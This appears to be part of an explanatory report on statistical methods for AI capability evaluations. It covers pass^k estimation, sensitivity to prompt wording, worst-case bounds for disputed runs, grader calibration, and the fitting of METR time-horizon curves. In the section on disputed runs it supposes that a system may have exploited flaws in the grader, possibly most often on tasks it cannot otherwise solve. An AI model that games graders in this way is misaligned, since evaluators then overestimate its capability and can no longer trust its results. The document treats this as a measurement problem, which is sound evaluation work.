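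The same calculation shows that a few failures reveal little about a single task. Six failures in six attempts, the most METR's standard procedure can produce, are compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%. This matters most when a report says that a system "cannot" do something dangerous, because a user who can try repeatedly may succeed at a task that the system failed in all of the evaluator's attempts.

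### Average success and reliable success

Repeated runs are still valuable because they show whether a system is reliable. Two systems can have the same average success rate of 60%, even if one always solves 60% of its tasks and never solves the others, while the other has a 60% chance on every task. Given five attempts at each task, the first system succeeds all five times on 60% of tasks and never on the rest. The second succeeds at least once on 99% of tasks, but all five times on only 8%.

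Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Evaluators can estimate both directly if they have made at least k attempts at each task. Raising the average success rate to the power of k usually gives the wrong answer for pass^k. If a system succeeded in four of five attempts at a task, the cubed rate is 51%, but the unbiased estimate of pass^3 is 40%, because only four of the ten possible groups of three attempts consist entirely of successes.

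Milletarì and Kundu used these measures to compare Qwen-3.8-27b, an open model, before and after further training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks. The trained version had a higher average success rate in all five areas of business. But when the measure was at least one success in 5 or 20 attempts, the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes do.

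The comparison also shows how easily the two target populations can be confused. On 104 banking tasks, average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. The paper reports a gain of 14.5 points with a standard error of 1.2. The standard error of the gain can be smaller than the other two because both versions attempted the same tasks, and a hard task lowers both scores. But run-to-run noise alone would produce an error of about 1.2 points with 20 attempts per task, so the figure appears to apply only to the gain on these 104 tasks. A standard error for banking tasks in general would also have to reflect how much the effect of training varied between tasks. The success rate rose on 69 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7. An evaluator can include that variation by calculating the gain on each task and dividing the standard deviation of the gains by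 √104.

### Is any score a direct measurement?

Jo and Wilson base their objection that every score presupposes a theory of capability partly on the kinds of error AI systems make. They trace the usual practice of averaging scores to classical test theory, which treats each observed score as a true score plus random error. Random errors cancel out over many questions. But Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate this assumption because superficial features, such as a question's wording, shift their performance systematically. Benchmark authors usually write each question once, in a similar style throughout, so averaging over more of their questions doesn't remove the effect.

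In one study, seven small open models did eight tasks from two benchmarks, including choosing the word that rhymes with another and spotting a sarcastic sentence. The models answered each question 20 times in its original form and in 20 reworded or reformatted versions. Average accuracy changed by up to 15 percentage points in either direction between the original and new versions. On the rhyming task, rewording helped one model and hurt two others, so no single correction would fix the original scores. Some rankings also changed. On 146 questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it with the new versions.

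Jo and Wilson also report that performance on a single question varied by 10 to 50 points across wordings. This figure is weaker evidence because they appear to have run each rewording only once, so every result was either right or wrong. Their measure of variation would therefore be large even for a model that ignored wording. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly whatever the wording would show a variation of 50 points, the highest value possible. The shifts in average accuracy don't have this problem, because they are averages over many questions and runs.

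The effects may also be smaller in more capable systems. In a preliminary test with five rewordings per question, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shifted by roughly 0 to 8 points on a film-recommendation task and by somewhat more on GPQA. Both models were already well behind the best available when the paper appeared in 2026, and the test does not show how much wording affects newer systems.

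Another part of the experiment supports the objection more strongly. Jo and Wilson analysed the same answers under four theories of capability. One Qwen model was as accurate at detecting sarcasm as at deciding whether words belonged to a category, but item response theory gave it a lower ability score for sarcasm because the category questions were harder. Two other theories gave different scores for social reasoning. Under one, the models' poor performance on film recommendations could reflect a lack of world knowledge, while under the other it could only reflect weak social reasoning.

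This experiment is consistent with the earlier reply that counting successes on stated tasks requires no theory of ability. All four analyses began with the same record of right and wrong answers, and none changed it. Jo and Wilson themselves describe a score under classical test theory as average performance on a fixed set of items, which is close to what an evaluator claims when reporting a direct estimate. The reply also covers the effect of wording. Accuracy on the original questions and average accuracy over 20 rewordings are separate target quantities, and an evaluator can obtain either by counting, so a 15-point difference between them doesn't make either count wrong.

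However, the reply makes the claim very narrow. A result that holds only for one wording gives little evidence of how the system will perform for users who phrase their requests differently, and the reversed rankings show that it can rank the wrong system higher. Evaluators who want a broader claim have to vary the wording and average over it, just as they have to add tasks to learn about a population of tasks. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators state which sources of variation they averaged over and which they held fixed. Choosing tasks and weights also involves a judgement about what is worth measuring, but that judgement determines the target quantity and doesn't affect the arithmetic that follows.

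The reply therefore supports the statement "the system succeeded in 60% of 200 runs on these 40 tasks, with the original wording". The broader claim that "the system can do 60% of software work" would also need evidence that the 40 tasks represent software work and that the wording makes little difference.

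## Reporting what the data only bound

An evaluator can calculate a single success rate only if they know how every run ended. If some runs remain in dispute, as in METR's 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest possible rates.

Suppose a system attempts 200 tasks, once each. It passes 120 and fails 60. Reviewers can't determine whether it passed the other 20, because it may have exploited a flaw in the grader.

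### From 200 tasks to a range

If all 20 disputed runs were failures, the system succeeded on 120 of the 200 tasks, or 60%. If they were all successes, it succeeded on 140, or 70%. Econometricians call these worst-case bounds because they allow for every possible outcome in the unknown cases. Each run that reviewers settle narrows the range by half a percentage point.

An evaluator might instead drop the disputed runs and report 120 out of 180, or 66.7%. This figure is right for the full suite only if the system genuinely succeeded in about 13 of the 20 disputed runs, the same proportion as in the rest. If it succeeded in only 2, because it exploits graders mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, the rate is 61%. Molinari classes this kind of assumption as non-refutable, meaning that no pattern in the settled runs could disprove it. An evaluator who reports 66.7% therefore needs outside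 evidence for the assumption, such as a closer review of some of the disputed logs.

### Adding sampling error

The range from 60% to 70% describes these 200 runs. An estimate of the success rate on similar tasks must also allow for sampling error. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, for the lower bound and √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points, for the upper bound.

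Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed an interval for this situation, which *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) describes as a standard tool. The analyst subtracts C standard errors from the lower bound and adds C standard errors to the upper bound, where C solves

Φ(C + w/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

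Here w is the width of the range, s is the larger of the two standard errors, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. In the example, w/s is about 2.9, so C is 1.645 and the interval runs from 54.3% to 75.3%.

The usual multiplier for a 95% interval is 1.96, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Imbens and Manski use a smaller one because the true rate can't be close to both ends of the range at once. If the true rate is 70%, the whole interval would lie above it only if the lower-bound estimate were about 4.5 standard errors too high, which almost never happens. The analyst can therefore allow the full 5% chance of error at the nearer end.

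With fewer disputed runs, the two ends move closer together and C rises towards 1.96, reaching about 1.84 with 2 disputed runs instead of 20. If analysts used 1.645 whenever any run was in dispute and the usual 1.96 when none was, an evaluation with one disputed run would have a shorter interval than an evaluation with none.

The interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, which is a weaker guarantee than a 95% chance of containing the whole range of possible rates. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) uses the same formula but describes the interval as covering the whole range at least 95% of the time, which Imbens and Manski do not claim. An evaluator who wants the stronger guarantee can use 1.96 at both ends, which gives 53.2% to 76.4%. Molinari reports an argument that policymakers who want their decisions to hold up in the worst case may prefer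 intervals that cover the whole range.

A report could set out the results as follows.

| Quantity | Value | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in these 200 runs | 60% to 70% | The 180 settled results are correct |
| The same rate, with disputed runs dropped | 66.7% | Disputed runs succeeded as often as the rest |
| Success rate on similar tasks, 95% interval | 54.3% to 75.3% | The tasks are an independent random sample |

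Molinari considers it important to print the range beside the interval, because readers can then see how much of the uncertainty comes from sample size and how much from gaps in the data. The evaluators also need to know this when they decide what to do next. If they ran ten times as many tasks with the same pattern of results, the interval would shrink to 58.2–71.7%, and no number of further tasks could make it narrower than 10 points. If they instead settled the 20 disputed runs and found 10 successes, the ordinary 95% interval would run from 58.4% to 71.6%, about as narrow as the interval they would get by running 1,800 more tasks.

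### The general formula and its conditions

Gao (2026), in *AGENTEVAL*, gives the general formula for these bounds. AgentEval is a system for assessing AI agents that records whether an agent satisfied its obligations in a task, violated them, or left the matter unresolved. If N records include S successes and U unresolved cases, the success rate lies between

S/N and (S + U)/N

Each unresolved record is either a success or a failure, so the U unresolved records add between 0 and U successes to the S that the evaluator has already established. The success rate over all N records therefore lies between S/N and (S + U)/N, regardless of why the records are unresolved.

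The range is valid only if every record has a true outcome, even if nobody knows it, and every settled label is correct. Its ends can be reached only if the unresolved records can take any combination of values. For example, if reviewers know that exactly one of two disputed runs was genuine, the range is still valid but wider than necessary.

One of Gao's experiments fails the first condition. Of its 32 runs, 30 finished, of which 23 succeeded, 2 failed and 5 were unresolved, so the formula gives a range of 76.7% to 93.3%. In the five unresolved runs, the agent asked for clarification and never received a trustworthy reply. Without one, the task did not define the correct output, so these runs had no underlying success or failure. Gao therefore treats the range as a count of unresolved cases, not as bounds on a success rate.

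Gao leaves the two unfinished runs out of N and reports them separately. Counting them as unresolved would give a range of 71.9% to 93.8%, and counting them as failures would give 71.9% to 87.5%. Readers can't interpret the range without knowing which rule the evaluator used.

Another experiment meets the conditions, and its true answer is known. In 192 runs of a customer-service benchmark, the agents correctly handled a product return 187 times, or 97.4%. Gao then withheld the evidence for 96 runs. The remaining records contained 92 successes and 4 failures, so the bounds on the success rate were 47.9% and 97.9%. The true rate was near the upper bound, but nobody could have known that from the remaining records.

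Gao also removed essential fields from copies of all 192 records. The basic checker marked every copy as a failure, although the agents' behaviour had not changed. A version that first checked for missing fields marked them all as unresolved. A grader that treats missing evidence as failure would turn a success rate of 97.4% into 0%, and readers could not tell why from the final score.

### When the grader makes mistakes

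AI graders often break the condition that settled labels are correct. Evaluators can try to correct for this by comparing the grader with human experts on a sample of runs. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. If it passes a share p of all runs, the corrected success rate is

(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

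A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures. If it passes 62% of all runs, the corrected success rate is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 60%.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) shows that this correction can fail when the grader's error rates depend on the kind of attempt. It cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labeled attempts by agents at web tasks. In that analysis, one grader's sensitivity fell from 84% for the shortest third of attempts to 18% for the longest third.

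In one of their worked examples, the experts' labels cover the kinds of attempt that make up 80% of a system's runs, but not the other 20%. The true success rate is 52.5%. Extrapolating from short attempts gives 43.1%, which is below every value that the data allow:

1. The runs with calibration labels contribute 44.5 percentage points to the overall success rate.
2. The other 20% of runs contribute nothing if they all failed and 20 points if they all succeeded. The identified set is therefore 44.5% to 64.5%.
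3. Since the true rate is 52.5%, these runs actually contribute 8 points, which means that 40% of them succeeded.
4. For the overall rate to be 43.1%, they would have to contribute −1.4 points, which would mean a success rate of −7%.

A correction can imply a negative success rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose the grader with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity is much stricter on long attempts, where it passes only 30% of successes and 5% of failures. If 40% of the long attempts succeed, it passes 15% of them. The correction assumes that it would pass 20% even if every attempt had failed, so the formula gives −0.05/0.70, or about −7%. Once the analyst averages this with results from other attempts, the overall rate can look plausible.

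If an evaluator calibrates the grader separately for many kinds of attempt, additional expert labels improve the estimate slowly. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 kinds of attempt. Increasing the number of labels from 600 to 4,800 raised the share of runs with enough calibration data from 21% to about 80%, and reduced the average error in the estimated success rate from 19 points to 8. When experts instead checked a random 12% of the system's own runs, and analysts used the results to correct the grader's verdicts, the average error was about 2 points. A random audit works better because every kind of attempt has a chance of being included.

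### A panel of AI graders

Evaluators cannot avoid human labels just by checking how often several AI graders agree. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to a category, such as runs that truly succeeded. If the graders' errors can be related in any way, their votes alone are compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%.

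Suppose three graders agree on passing 65% of runs, agree on rejecting 25%, and disagree on the remaining 10%. They might be responding to something unrelated to success, such as a confident closing message. Their votes would then follow the same pattern for successes and failures, and evaluators would see that pattern whether 10% or 90% of the runs had succeeded. Adding more graders or repeating the question doesn't rule this out. Neither does assuming that real successes receive at least as many passing votes on average as failures, because the averages could still be equal. Chen and colleagues show that, without stronger assumptions, any reliable 95% interval for the success rate would have to stretch from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

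Older methods get a single answer by assuming that graders make mistakes independently. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption because language models share training data and methods. In a simulated example by Ameur and colleagues, where three graders made related errors, assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2% when the true value was 52.5%. The error was small here, but an evaluator can't tell from the votes alone how large the error is.

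Calibrating a grader against known answers narrows the range. Suppose an AI grader passes 130 of the 200 runs, or 65%, and its sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%. Because it passes at least 90% of real successes, the success rate can't exceed 0.65/0.9, or 72.2%. Because it passes at most 10% of real failures, the success rate must be at least (0.65 − 0.1)/0.9, or 61.1%. If the evaluator can guarantee only 80% for each, the range widens to about 56–81%.

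Chen and colleagues prove that tighter bounds are impossible from a pass-or-fail grader using these facts alone. The guarantees must also hold for the system under test, and a sample of short attempts would not establish that for a system that mostly makes long ones. Evaluators who use several graders should record how each one voted. In an application to toxic text with three language models, calibrating each model separately gave a range about half as wide as using only the number of positive votes.

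### A precise curve and an open question

Undisputed results can still leave questions open. Analysts have used METR's time-horizon curve to ask whether an agent's risk of failure per minute of human work changes as it gets further into a task. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the risk was constant, but in 2026 he concluded that it declines.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curve can't support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. An agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard task 10% of the time. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and about 36% of three-hour tasks. Success falls by half over the first hour but by only 18% over the second and 11% over the third. The risk appears to decline,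 although it is constant within every task, because most attempts at hard tasks fail in the first hour and the attempts that remain are mostly at easy tasks.

In Zhao's model, a number k describes how the risk changes within a task. The risk falls if k is below 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and rises if it is above 1. A curve with slope β is compatible with any k greater than or equal to β, so the data give k a lower bound but no upper bound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β of about 1, taken at face value, would be compatible with a constant or rising risk. Testing more tasks would make the estimate of β more precise, but METR couldn't rule out a rising risk however accurately it measured the curve.

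Repeated runs of the same task give more information about k. In the model, requiring two successes instead of one has the same effect on the success rate as making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/k). If k is 1, for example, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on one-hour tasks as once on two-hour tasks. Zhao gives the example of a curve with a β of 0.8. At the 50% horizon, the chance that two runs both succeed is 33% if k is 0.8, 36% if it is 1, and 43% if it is 2. Running each task only once would not distinguish between these cases.

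This method relies on assumptions that METR's data can't verify. Runs of a task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, and the mix of difficulties must be the same at every task length. The first part of a long task must also carry the same risk as a complete short task. Runs that evaluators launch together may share an infrastructure fault, which would make their results agree more often and inflate the estimate of k. To avoid this, Zhao also compared runs from different batches.

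In METR's original data, those comparisons contradicted a constant or falling average risk for all five frontier models. With the newer task suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao does not conclude that the risk rises, because the results could also mean that human completion time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. To settle the question, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

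### Results at the edge of a suite

When a system passes every task in a suite, the results give only a lower bound on its time horizon. Suppose the longest tasks take a human eight hours. If there are enough of them to rule out luck, the system's 50% horizon for such work is more than eight hours. An analyst could fit a curve and estimate a horizon of 30 hours, but that value would depend on the curve's assumed shape, because there are no failures on long tasks to show where the system's success declines. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours reflects the same difficulty.

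Chemists face a similar problem with detection limits. If a laboratory's instrument can't reliably detect less than 1 microgram of arsenic per litre of water, the laboratory reports a clean sample as "less than 1", not as zero. Such results are hard to average. In *Fabricating Data* (2006), the environmental statistician Dennis Helsel criticised the common practice of replacing them with half the detection limit, which adds invented values to the data. Statistical methods for censored data avoid this by treating "less than 1" as a range.

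Evaluators can likewise record a result as "more than 8 hours" in tables and trend charts. If they entered it as 8 hours, progress would seem to stall as systems reached the suite's ceiling. If they entered the extrapolated 30 hours, part of the trend would come from the assumed shape of the curve.

They also have to decide when to report a limit and when to report an estimate. In *Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals* (1998), the physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins warned against making this choice after seeing the data. They imagined a physicist measuring a quantity that can't be negative. If the result is less than three standard errors above zero, the physicist publishes a 90% upper limit, and otherwise a 90% two-sided interval. Either method would be right 90% of the time if the physicist always used it.

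Switching between them makes errors more common. Suppose the true value is two standard errors above zero. In 10% of experiments, the measurement is so low that the upper limit falls below the true value. In another 5%, the measurement is so high that the whole two-sided interval lies above the true value. The physicist is therefore wrong 15% of the time while claiming an error rate of 10%. Feldman and Cousins solved this with a single procedure, fixed in advance, that produces either a limit or a two-sided interval depending on the data.

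Evaluators can apply the same principle with a simpler rule. Before testing, they might decide to report an estimated horizon only if the system fails at least a certain number of the longest tasks, and otherwise to report a lower limit. Without such a rule, a developer could choose whichever form made a result look better.

### When bounds are too wide

A range is too wide only if it doesn't answer the reader's question. Even the 95% interval of 54.3–75.3% supports the claim that the system can complete more than half of such tasks. If the question is whether it can complete more than 65%, the data don't settle it, and reporting 66.7% would hide that. Molinari criticises the view that data must either determine a quantity exactly or reveal nothing useful about it.

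A modest assumption can also narrow the range. If reviewers are confident that the system succeeded no more often in the disputed runs than in the settled ones, the upper bound falls from 70% to 66.7%. The evaluator would get the same 66.7% by dropping the disputed runs, so under this assumption that figure is the highest possible rate rather than a central estimate.

Wide ranges are a more serious problem when evaluators compare systems. If one system's success rate is 60–70% and another's is 55–65%, the first could be up to 15 points better or up to 5 points worse, so ranking them by midpoint could give the wrong order. Ameur and colleagues simulated a case in which the midpoints were slightly misleading. In 1,000 trials, ranking by midpoint never got the full order right, whereas lists of each system's possible ranks always included the true one. Evaluators who need a definite ranking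 have to settle more of the disputed runs or defend an assumption about them.

### When a narrow range is a warning

Worst-case bounds assume nothing about the missing outcomes, so a false assumption about those outcomes can't make them too narrow. Bounds that use further assumptions can be too narrow if one of those assumptions is false. Suppose that evaluators combine two checks on separate samples. The first gives an estimated lower bound of 78% on the success rate, with a standard error of 3 points, and the second gives an estimated upper bound of 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. If the evaluators widen each bound by 1.645 standard errors, they get an interval from 73.1% to 75.3%, even though the estimated lower bound is above the estimated upper bound.

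The interval is only about two points wide because the checks conflict, and they overlap only after allowing for sampling error. Readers could easily mistake the narrow interval for a very precise result. One of the checks may well depend on a false assumption, such as a grader error rate that doesn't apply to this system.

Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed a safeguard in which the analyst also calculates an average of the two bounds, weighted by their standard errors, and an ordinary 95% interval around that average. The final interval includes every value in either of the two intervals. In this example, the average is 74.1% and the final interval is 69.8–78.4%. Stoye accepts that the average's meaning may be unclear if an assumption is wrong, so the evaluators should still look for the faulty check.

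The 200-task example does not need the safeguard, because its upper bound counts the disputed runs as successes and its lower bound counts them as failures, so the two can never cross. Stoye considers Imbens and Manski's interval valid for most bounds of this type, and he urges analysts to work out, before seeing any data, whether their bounds could cross.

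## Reporting a value read off a fitted curve

Evaluators can count successes and failures directly, but a time horizon also depends on the equation that they fit to those results.

### The equation behind a time horizon

In METR's curve, the probability p of success on a task that takes a human time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The odds of success on a task of length t, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds by 2^β, which is 2 when β is 1 and about 1.5 when β is 0.6.

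Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore have different 80% horizons. If both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours for a system with a β of 0.6 and about 2.1 hours for one with a β of 0.8.

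The gap grows at higher success rates. The same two systems would have 99% horizons of about 20 seconds and 2.3 minutes. No existing task suite could check these values. METR (2026) estimated in its January note on the method's limits that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If faulty tasks limited every system's score to 98%, every system would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

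METR chooses h and β separately for each system by maximum likelihood, which means it picks the pair of values that makes the observed results most probable. Under this method, a failure on a task where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts about ten times as much against the curve as a failure where it predicts 50%. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

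### How far 12 hours could move

In METR's March 2026 reanalysis, Alexander Barry tested how much the published horizons depend on choices like these. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose results constrained the curve least because the model was closest to the limit of what the suite could measure.

On 3 March, METR corrected a regularization mistake in its curve fitting. The penalty grew with the square of the slope, β², and so favoured shallow curves. Barry found that it had raised the 50% horizons of strong systems, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing it cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The newsletter Natural 20 had reported METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching 98 hours. Two days after the correction, METR's Ajeya Cotra gave a figure of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours,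 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

Barry then fitted eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One gave every system the same slope. Another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so the predicted failure rate was at least 0.5% even on the easiest tasks. A third used a Weibull curve, which medical researchers use to model survival times, with task failure in place of death. Several others, including a rolling average of success on tasks within a factor of two of a given length, made few assumptions about the curve's shape. Among the reasonable fits for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2. Results for most other systems varied less.

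He also checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. He removed one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted the curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the system's actual results on the missing family. The shared slope did best on both measures of error. METR's own curve, the Weibull curve and a local regression all did similarly well. This is some reason for METR to prefer a shared slope, but the test can't show which of the other curves is right.

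The table gives his main results for Claude Opus 4.6. The approximate values for the shared slope and the 80% horizons follow from percentage changes he reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every system | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h | over 2 h |
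| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

METR's fit implies a β of about 0.6. The shared slope is steeper, at about 0.8, so it gives a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon. Counting every short task as solved, which is only a diagnostic, also steepens the curve, to a β of about 0.9.

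For most systems, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mainly because of a few machine-learning research tasks. It succeeded every time on one task that its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had always failed. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry noted that Opus 4.6 is particularly strong at this kind of optimisation work. He suspected that the result shows how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

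### Noise in the human times

Errors in estimated task lengths tend to push long horizons upwards, because the tasks with the longest estimates usually include more overestimates than underestimates. In one of two attempts to measure this effect, Barry capped every task length at eight hours, and recent systems' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks can't account for all of the long horizons.

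His second method, called SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), produced the noise-corrected values in the table. He added random errors to the task lengths, refitted the curve and recorded how much the horizon changed. He repeated this with different amounts of noise, then extended the relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. Nobody can test that last step, because the existing data already contain errors.

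The simulations also varied widely. When Barry added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the middle 95% of results ranged from no change to a 150% increase. He could not rule out any true reduction between 0% and 60%. The corrected value of 7 hours 38 minutes is extrapolated from one fitted curve using another, so a report should not present it as the horizon METR would have found with perfect timings.

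The correction brought the methods' estimates closer together. Before it, METR's curve gave 12 hours and the shared slope gave about 8 hours 20 minutes. Afterwards, those two and two other curves gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Some of the disagreement between curves may therefore come from errors in the task lengths.

### Does it matter if the interval already covers it?

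Barry concluded that reasonable changes to the analysis generally left horizons within METR's published intervals. He thought the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve, because a different sample of tasks could often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. All the 50% horizons in the table fall within the Claude Opus 4.6 interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

This is more reassuring about the intervals than about the point estimate. A sampling interval allows for luck in the choice of tasks, which could push the estimate either way. Most of Barry's changes lowered the 50% horizon, which suggests that 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low. The changes can also add up, which an analyst who tries each one separately could miss. With private tasks only and a correction for noise, the Weibull curve gave 5 hours 13 minutes and the curve with a reliability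 ceiling gave 5 hours 9 minutes, both just below the interval.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found larger differences from METR's values for less capable systems. They first defined the horizon without a curve, as the human completion time at which a system succeeds on half of its runs in a stated population of tasks. This definition requires that success fall steadily as tasks get longer. Different curves then estimate the same quantity, and an analyst can compare the curves on held-out tasks.

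METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, using a monotone spline. This is a flexible curve, built from joined pieces, that can flatten but never turn downwards. All 26 systems shared one spline, so every system's results helped to determine the curve's shape. Barry had found no improvement with splines, and Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because Barry fitted a separate one to each system.

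Their first model makes only this change to the shared-slope curve. Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, so one one-hour task can be harder than another, and it accounts for similarities within task families and agreement between repeated runs.

In both models, difficulty barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

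A horizon in a flat stretch of the curve is also sensitive to small changes. Suppose a system succeeds on 52% of 2-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon lies somewhere between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising its success rate by three points at every length would put the horizon above 30 minutes, and lowering it by three points would put it below 2 minutes, more than a fifteenfold difference. A small change in how an analyst smooths the results can have as large an effect.

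To test their models, Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of error with three ways of weighting the tasks. On all 12, both models had lower average error than the shared-slope curve, which had beaten METR's original curve on 11. For most individual systems, the comparison was too uncertain to establish a difference, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the systems.

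Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new models changed these horizons substantially and moved some outside METR's 95% intervals. This limits how far Barry's conclusion extends, because an interval that covers the reasonable alternatives for one system can miss them for another.

For the strongest systems, the new models nearly coincide with the shared-slope curve, so the flat stretch barely changes their horizons. This agreement does not support the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6, because Barry's shared-slope fit put it closer to 8 hours.

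Nguyen and Fithian's second model also gives each system an ability score, which is not in units of time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons estimated by the new models did. METR's method may therefore measure relative ability well even where it converts that ability into the wrong number of minutes.

### Inside and beyond the tested range

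Nguyen and Fithian could find the flat stretch because METR has tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Nobody could find a similar stretch between 50 and 500 hours with a suite whose longest task takes 30 hours. They see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time continues for longer tasks. Difficulty might level off again or start to rise steeply.

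With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the fitted curve gives a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task and a 22% chance on a 100-hour task. METR can check the first figure only roughly, because it has few tasks near that length, and can't check the second at all. The same equation produces both figures, so readers can't tell which one is supported by test data unless the report gives the range of task lengths tested.

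A 12-hour horizon is within the range of task lengths but near the upper end. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra also did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

Adding longer tasks would extend the range, but it might also change what the horizon measures. METR points out that its tasks are all self-contained, while most tasks that take people months require collaboration. Analysts could reasonably define a month-long task in different ways and get quite different trends.

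In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that METR's task suite looks exhausted only because METR uses a 50% success threshold, and that there is plenty of headroom at 80%. He is right that an 80% horizon of an hour or two is well inside the tested range. METR has more tasks of about that length, so evaluators can compare the horizon with the system's actual success rate on them. But analysts still read the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve, and a value inside the tested range can still depend heavily on the choice of curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon varied more between curves than the 50% horizon did.

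### "At least 16 hours"

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview hits 16hr eval window* (2026), which relays METR's announcement, gives the model's estimated 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to its page on 8 May, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

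"At least 16 hours" probably means that METR's fitted curve crossed 50% at 16 hours or later, and that METR didn't say how much later because it couldn't measure that reliably. If so, the figure is a model-conditioned estimate cut off at the limit of METR's reliable range. It is not a lower bound in the usual sense, because the interval starts at 8.5 hours and so the data don't rule out horizons below 16 hours. The interval also comes from fitted curves, and its upper end is nearly twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

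An evaluator could get a lower bound by making the much weaker assumption that success falls as tasks get longer. Under that assumption, the system's average success rate on tasks of eight hours or more can't be higher than its success rate at exactly eight hours. If it completes more than half of those tasks, its 50% horizon must be more than eight hours, whatever the shape of the curve.

METR's suite has 31 tasks of that length. Suppose a system attempts each of them once and succeeds on 21. If the tasks were independent, a system with a true success rate of 50% would do at least that well only about 3.5% of the time, so the result would be fairly strong evidence for a horizon above eight hours. With 20 successes, the probability would be 7.5%, above the usual 5% threshold. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because related tasks tend to have the same result and few of these tasks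 have measured human times. A bound of 16 hours would rest on even fewer tasks.

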